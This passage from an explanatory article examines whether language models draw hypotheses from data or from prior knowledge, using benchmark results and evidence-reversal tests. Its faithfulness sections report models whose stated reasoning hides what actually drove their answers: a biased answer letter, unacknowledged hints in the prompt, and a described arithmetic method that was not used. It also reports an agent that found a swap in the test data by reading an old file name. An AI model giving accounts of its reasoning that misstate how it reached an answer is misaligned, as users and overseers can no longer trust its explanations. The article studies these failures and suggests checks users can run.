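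To check whether GPT-6 Astra used the measurements, Yang and Shi showed it the same experiments with the results hidden or shuffled. On NAS-Bench-201, about 69% of its claims were true with hidden results and 50% with real ones. With shuffled results, the share fell to about 19%, which shows that false data could override a good prior.

Accuracy isn't the only aim, since a model can be accurate by proposing what everyone already expects. Yang and Shi therefore compared each claim with the predictions of other models:

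$$R = \sum_h (T_h - \pi_h).$$

$T_h$ is 1 if claim $h$ is true and 0 if it is false, and $\pi_h$ is the probability that the other models gave it, adjusted to fit the benchmark. A claim given a probability of 30% adds 0.7 if it is true and subtracts 0.3 if it is false. On both benchmarks, GPT-6 Astra scored higher by this measure with real measurements than with hidden ones. On NAS-Bench-201, however, its accuracy fell, and the gain depended partly on how Yang and Shi adjusted the probabilities.

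Changing how claims were selected worked better for Sonnet. It drafted 30 claims without any measurements, then kept the ten that it judged true but predicted other models would doubt. This raised $R$ by 1.77 per set of ten claims and accuracy from 79% to 83%. It isn't clear why this worked. The claims Sonnet kept were not the ones it rated most likely in a separate test, and about ten recurring claims accounted for most of the gain. Yang and Shi confirmed the result for only one model on one benchmark.

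### When a prior should help

Whether a prior helps on average depends on how often it is right. If it matches the true rule with probability $p$, the expected change from the neutral score is

$$p\,(M-N) - (1-p)\,(N-I).$$

Model P's prior helps it by 25 points when right and harms it by 35 when wrong, so the model benefits on average if its prior is right more than 58% of the time. If its prior were as reliable as GPT-4o's predictions of correlation signs, it would gain about 12 points on average.

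A prior should count for more when there are few data or the data are noisy. Suppose a model estimates a number and its prior has variance $\tau^2$. It then reads $n$ measurements whose random errors have variance $\sigma^2$. If both follow normal distributions, Bayes' rule gives the prior a weight of

$$w = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + n\tau^2}.$$

If $\sigma^2$ is four times $\tau^2$, the prior should have a weight of 44% after five measurements and 4% after 100. Doubling the typical size of the errors makes $\sigma^2$ four times larger, which raises these weights to 76% and 14%. Ma and colleagues' results fit the prediction that the prior matters less with more data, since names helped much more with five examples than with 100.

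The evidence about noise is weaker, because none of these studies varied the noise while also hiding the names. Yang and Shi's experiments suggest that models may need a warning that results are noisy. Sonnet seemed to give less weight to results when the prompt described them as noisy, but a note that each result came from a single network didn't make it more cautious.

Sometimes more data of the same kind does not help, as with the beams whose depth always equalled their width. Causal questions often have this problem, because data may show that two variables are related without showing which causes the other. In *When Should Semantic Priors Enter Partially-Identified Causal Discovery?*, Mohsin, Bin Ather and colleagues (2026) found that language models' suggestions about the direction were better than chance, but warned that a wrong suggestion can rule out the true causal structure, so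 that further analysis starts from a false assumption.

A prior is also more likely to help when the true rule resembles what the model read in training, as HypoBench's easiest admission rules do. It can help even when the data are unfamiliar. With five examples, the models that Ma and colleagues tested made smaller errors than standard statistical methods on all six datasets released after the models' training ended. But knowing the subject isn't enough, just as memorising a formula didn't help models find the complete new law in SciLaws-Bench. GPT-5.4 had probably read a lot about reactions like the one in which it avoided CgMe-PPh, but most of those sources would have recommended X-Phos.

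## What the tests imply for trusting a model's explanations

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers knew the right answer. People who ask a model to explain their own data usually don't, and they have to decide whether to believe the explanation. They may want to know whether it is true, whether the model based it on the data, and whether the model's account of its reasoning matches how it produced the answer.

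Whether a rule is true is a separate question from where the model got it and whether the model describes its method accurately. Suppose a model reads a college's records and writes that the college admits students with an A in maths, adding that it compared the grades of admitted and rejected applicants. The model may have recalled this rule instead of taking it from the records, and the rule could still be true. Even a rule taken from the records may be false, because a few dozen applicants can fit a rule by chance. The model may also never have compared the grades.

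An inverted rule tests only whether the data led to the hypothesis. Finding the F rule shows that records can change a model's answer, but not that its hypothesis about another college is true or that the model would describe its own reasoning accurately.

Reading a model's work more closely can't replace changing the data. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) point out that two models could produce the same analysis and answer from one dataset, yet respond differently if the evidence were reversed. In one run, they deleted the gene PECAM1 from a dataset and asked an agent which gene identifies the cells that line blood vessels. The agent noticed that PECAM1 was missing and chose it anyway, as "the only option left". It answered correctly and explained its choice candidly, but the answer didn't come from the data.

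### Convincing explanations that predict badly

In HypoBench, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the hypotheses from the real-world tasks for plausibility and novelty on a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows the average ratings across the four models that wrote the hypotheses, and the accuracy of their predictions on cases from a different source.

| Method | Plausibility | Novelty | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
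| Research literature only | 4.17 | 2.07 | 61.4% |
| HypoGeniC with research literature | 4.12 | 2.48 | 76.1% |
| Zero-shot generation | 4.08 | 2.35 | 62.9% |
| HypoGeniC | 3.94 | 2.53 | 72.8% |
| Simple prompting | 3.84 | 2.55 | 67.6% |
| Iterative refinement | 3.75 | 2.80 | 67.5% |

Of the three methods with the most plausible hypotheses, one was the most accurate of all the methods and the other two were the least accurate. Hypotheses drawn only from the literature were the most plausible and the least novel, and they made the worst predictions.

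The plausibility ratings cover a narrow range, and GPT-4o was given the relevant literature, so hypotheses taken from that literature were almost certain to score well. Plausibility also depends largely on agreement with what people already believe. A correct hypothesis that a college admits failing students would get a low rating because it contradicts those beliefs, which is also why a model is unlikely to propose it.

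SciGame, the benchmark that pairs original laws with altered ones, has a stricter test of explanations. GPT-6 Astra compares each explanation with the true law and scores it 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of three criteria: whether it correctly describes how the inputs affect the result, whether it gives a valid comparison or scaling consequence, and whether it stays within what the evidence supports. The explanation's overall score is the average of the three. GPT-6 Astra isn't told whether the submitted formula passed.

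On the altered recent laws, GPT-5.6 Terra's explanations scored higher but its predictions scored much lower when it chose its own experiments than when it had four fixed observations. With its own experiments, its explanations averaged 0.815 and its predictions 0.060, and only 1.4% of its runs (one in 72) met the strict standard for the formula. With the fixed observations, its explanations scored 0.635 and its predictions 0.426.

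Missing formulas probably explain part of this contrast. Four of Terra's 72 runs made predictions within tolerance, which accounts for nearly all of the 0.060. The other runs must have scored close to zero, and a formula that was merely inaccurate would rarely score that low. Terra may often have described the law fairly well without submitting a usable formula.

GPT-6 Astra's results on the altered historical laws are a cleaner example. With four fixed observations, its explanations scored 0.764 on average, yet 80% of its runs made at least one prediction outside the tolerance and none recovered the exact law. In SciGame's altered pendulum law, a heavier pendulum swings more slowly, although mass makes no difference to a real one. An explanation can be right about this without specifying how much slower the swing is. That may be enough for a reader, but predicting the swing time requires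 the formula. Zhao and colleagues note that their judge is one of the models they tested.

### Whether the evidence changed the answer

Zhang and Li tested much newer models than HypoBench did, and used real data. They edited the data files behind 18 questions about gene activity in individual cells. Some edits removed the evidence for the correct answer, and others reversed it, for example by moving a gene's activity to a different cell type. They confirmed every edit with a statistic they had chosen in advance. The table gives the average benchmark score for the original answer from agents running Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5.

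| Data the agents received | Score for the original answer |
|---|---|
| Original data | 95% |
| No data | 83% |
| Evidence removed | 77% |
| Evidence reversed | 30% |

The likelihood ratio that applied to admission records also applies here. The agents were about 1.2 times as likely to give the original answer when the evidence was present as when it was missing (95/77), so someone who sees only the answer learns very little about whether the data supported it. The ratio is still modest, at about 3.2, when the comparison is between the original evidence and reversed evidence.

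Zhang and Li counted a correct answer as grounded in the evidence only if the agent also followed the reversal and, when the evidence was missing, either changed its answer or reported the problem. By this standard, accuracy fell from 95% to 41%. The questions were multiple choice, so an agent could sometimes use the remaining data to rule out the other options, and about one in five correct runs fitted this pattern. Most of the runs that kept the original answer after a reversal never mentioned a conflict, so they don't show the agent distrusting the data, as a scientist might if the data contradicted well-known biology.

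Prior knowledge seems to be a large part of the reason. On the ten questions about particular genes, Zhang and Li replaced every gene's name with a meaningless code. Accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, while accuracy with data hardly changed, so the agents could analyse the data. They followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs with the codes, compared with 58% with the real names.

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) examined the models' reasoning instead of editing the evidence. They ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B more than 25,000 times in eight scientific domains. Some tasks mainly required following a procedure, such as simulating a material. Others required forming and testing hypotheses, such as identifying unknown ions by adding reagents or working out a hidden resistor network from measurements.

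Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each step in a sample of runs as a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence, a judgement, an update or a commitment, and marked which steps depended on which. In 68% of these runs, the agent obtained a result and did not use it. In 53%, it stated a hypothesis and never tested it. Agents revised a belief after contrary evidence in 26% of runs and never updated their beliefs in 71%. They tested one hypothesis in several independent ways in only 7%.

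The 68% is the share of runs in which an agent neglected evidence, so a long run with a single neglected result could count. An agent whose first hypothesis is right may have nothing to revise. Agents also neglected evidence more often in procedural tasks (82%) than in tasks that called for hypotheses (60%), where neglect matters more. The labels seem sound, since they agreed with human labels 95.7% of the time on 25 runs. But Ríos-García and colleagues didn't compare matched and inverted versions of a task, so their results don't show that the agents ignored evidence because of prior beliefs.

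Better instructions may not be enough to fix this. Ríos-García and colleagues started some agents partway through an earlier successful run, with its reasoning and results already in the conversation. One or two steps from that run were enough to help with procedural tasks. Agents improved at identifying ions and working out molecular structures only when they received nearly the whole solution.

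### Whether the stated reasoning is the real cause

Many models write out their reasoning before answering, which is called *chain of thought*. Relying on this reasoning to find out whether the data affected the answer is risky. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Turpin and colleagues arranged multiple-choice options so that the correct one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that letter even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models justified their answers in detail but never mentioned the pattern.

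Later experimenters put a suggested answer in the prompt. Models usually adopted it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the suggestion only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Barez and colleagues cite other researchers' warning that such tests can overstate the problem. They also note that a model's stated reasoning differs most from the real causes of its answer when the model already believes the answer and uses the reasoning to justify it. A model that expects the A rule before reading any admission records is in this position.

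A model can explain its answer with a correct method that it didn't use. Researchers traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal computation as it added 36 and 59, and found that it combined ordinary calculation with something like a lookup table for numbers near 36 and 60. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one.

Some evidence does support trusting a model's explanations. According to the review in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), stated reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task. An agent that takes 20 written steps to fit an unfamiliar formula probably depends on those steps, but it can recall a familiar rule without writing any.

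Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether explanations help an observer predict what a model will do next. A model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain why. A second model then predicts the first model's answer for a similar patient, once with the explanation and once without. The score is

$$\text{gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}},$$

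where $A$ is the accuracy of these predictions. If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, they remove 9 of 30 possible points of error, a gain of 30%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and found that each model's explanations helped five models predict its answers, with gains from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer. Yet between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five predicting models. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers exchanged the men and women, it swerved into the men despite that principle.

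### Checks a user can run

A user can apply the same ideas to an ordinary dataset. Each check should start in a new conversation, or the model may repeat its earlier answer. The user can also run the original prompt several times to see how much the hypotheses vary when nothing has changed. File names need checking too, because they can reveal what was altered. During development of Zhang and Li's test, one agent read an old file name stored inside a compressed file and discovered that they had swapped two genes.

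The easiest check is to ask the model for hypotheses twice, once with the records and once with only the question and a description of the columns, and compare the two lists. If a hypothesis appears on both, the model didn't need the records to write it, although the records may still support it. Hypotheses that appear only with the records are more likely to reflect something the model learned from them.

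Renaming variables helps to show what their names contributed to a model's answer. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) gives an example from programming. A function with inputs called "max" and "min" returned whole numbers from 2 to 11 when those inputs were 10 and 2. Gemma-3-27B got the range wrong in 26 of 30 attempts, usually giving it as 2 to 9. With the inputs renamed "a" and "b", it made the error once in 30 attempts. The model seems to have relied on the limits suggested by the original names instead of the arithmetic.

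If a model still proposes a hypothesis when the names are neutral, it can probably find that hypothesis in the data. If it no longer does, it had relied partly on the names, which isn't always a fault.

Readers can test whether a hypothesis is true by using it to predict cases that the model hasn't seen, preferably from another source. It should predict them better than hypotheses that the model wrote without data. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) reports a similar comparison, in which hypotheses developed from data outperformed direct prompting with few or no examples by 10% to 12%. A simple rule is best applied by hand or with a short program, since a model may fill gaps in the hypothesis from its own knowledge.

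Good predictions still don't guarantee a sound explanation. In SciLaws-Bench, the formula that best fitted one nuclear-physics dataset contained a peak that doesn't exist. When Huang and colleagues compared pairs of models on the same problem, the better-fitting formula was more scientifically valid only 53.6% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

None of these checks shows whether the model's stated reasoning is accurate. A user can test that by changing a detail given as decisive in that reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes. Tools that interpret a model's internal activity can't yet replace this test. Karvonen and colleagues tried three, and none helped an observer predict which edits to a prompt would change the model's behaviour.

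### A label swap on twelve records

Swapping the labels is the closest a user can get to an inverted rule. Suppose a model proposes two hypotheses from a college's records of 12 applicants, that an A in maths helps applicants and that strong extracurricular activities do. The user swaps "admitted" and "rejected" throughout the records and asks again.

| Applicants | Original: admitted | Original: rejected | Swapped: admitted | Swapped: rejected |
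|---|---|---|---|---|
| A in maths | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Lower maths grade | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Strong activities | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Few activities | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The maths hypothesis fits 10 of the 12 original records and 2 of the swapped ones. If one label in six is wrong, each record shifts the odds between this hypothesis and its opposite by a factor of 5. After the swap, the opposite fits eight more records than the maths hypothesis does, so the records favour it by $5^8$, or about 390,000 to 1. Even someone who started with odds of 95 to 1 for the maths hypothesis should then prefer the opposite by about 4,100 to 1, provided they trust the labels.

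| What the model writes about maths after the swap | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The college prefers students without an A | The records can override the model's prior here |
| The college prefers students with an A | The prior outweighed the records, or the model ignored them |
| Maths grades don't matter | The records weakened the prior, but the model missed the new pattern |
| Someone seems to have reversed the labels | The model read the records but trusted its prior more |

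The last answer is sensible and more useful than silently keeping the old rule. To make that answer less likely, the user can state in both versions of the prompt that the decisions are accurate and that the college may have unusual rules.

The hypothesis about activities fits 6 of 12 records both before and after the swap, so the data gave no reason to propose it. It most likely came from the model's prior belief that colleges value activities. If the model keeps the hypothesis after the swap, the swap alone doesn't reveal that the data never supported it, but counting the records it fits does.

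A clean reversal doesn't make the maths hypothesis true, either. An unrelated yes-or-no feature has about a 4% chance of fitting at least 10 of 12 records in one direction or the other. With 20 such features, the chance that at least one does so is about 54%. A model that based its hypothesis on this coincidence would still reverse it perfectly when the labels changed, and only testing it on new applicants could reveal the mistake.

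### When relying on a prior is reasonable

An explanation that fails these checks may still be right, as the A rule would be for many real colleges. When Ma and colleagues gave models five examples from scientific datasets, adding the correct variable names improved predictions for 93 of 100 model-dataset combinations. When the examples weren't enough to tell which input was which, Gemini 3 Flash, which relied on names most, had a typical error of 17%, compared with 46% for DeepSeek-V3.2, which relied on them least. A user with only a few measurements would therefore get much less accurate predictions by permanently hiding the names.

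Research often aims to find exceptions. Ma and colleagues warn that new observations are often few and depart from established knowledge, so a model with a strong prior may discount them. They suggest using models with weaker priors when such a departure is likely.

A hypothesis that came from a model's prior beliefs shouldn't make anyone more confident, even if it is true. Suppose a researcher believes from the literature that a treatment works, and a model trained on the same literature is given the trial data and produces the same conclusion. If the model would have produced that conclusion whatever the data showed, its answer gives the researcher no new evidence, and treating it as a second opinion would count the literature twice.

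Failure in an artificial world is also limited evidence of failure on real data. Liu and colleagues state that scores on their synthetic datasets don't directly predict real-world discovery. They use the scores to diagnose particular weaknesses, such as sensitivity to noise.

SciLaws-Bench uses the same problems for real measurements and altered laws, which gives some idea of how far results in artificial worlds carry over to real data. Across the 14 models, those that fitted the real data better on average also recovered more of the altered laws, with a correlation of 0.83. But for GPT-6, the correlation between the two scores across problems was only 0.06. Results in artificial worlds can therefore help someone choose a model, but they are a poor guide to which of its explanations will hold up. On the Keeling curve, a record of atmospheric carbon dioxide, GPT-5.5 beat the published formula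 on real data but recovered only the general trend in the altered version. On a problem about how materials bend light of different colours, it recovered the altered law completely but did worse than the published formula on the real measurements.
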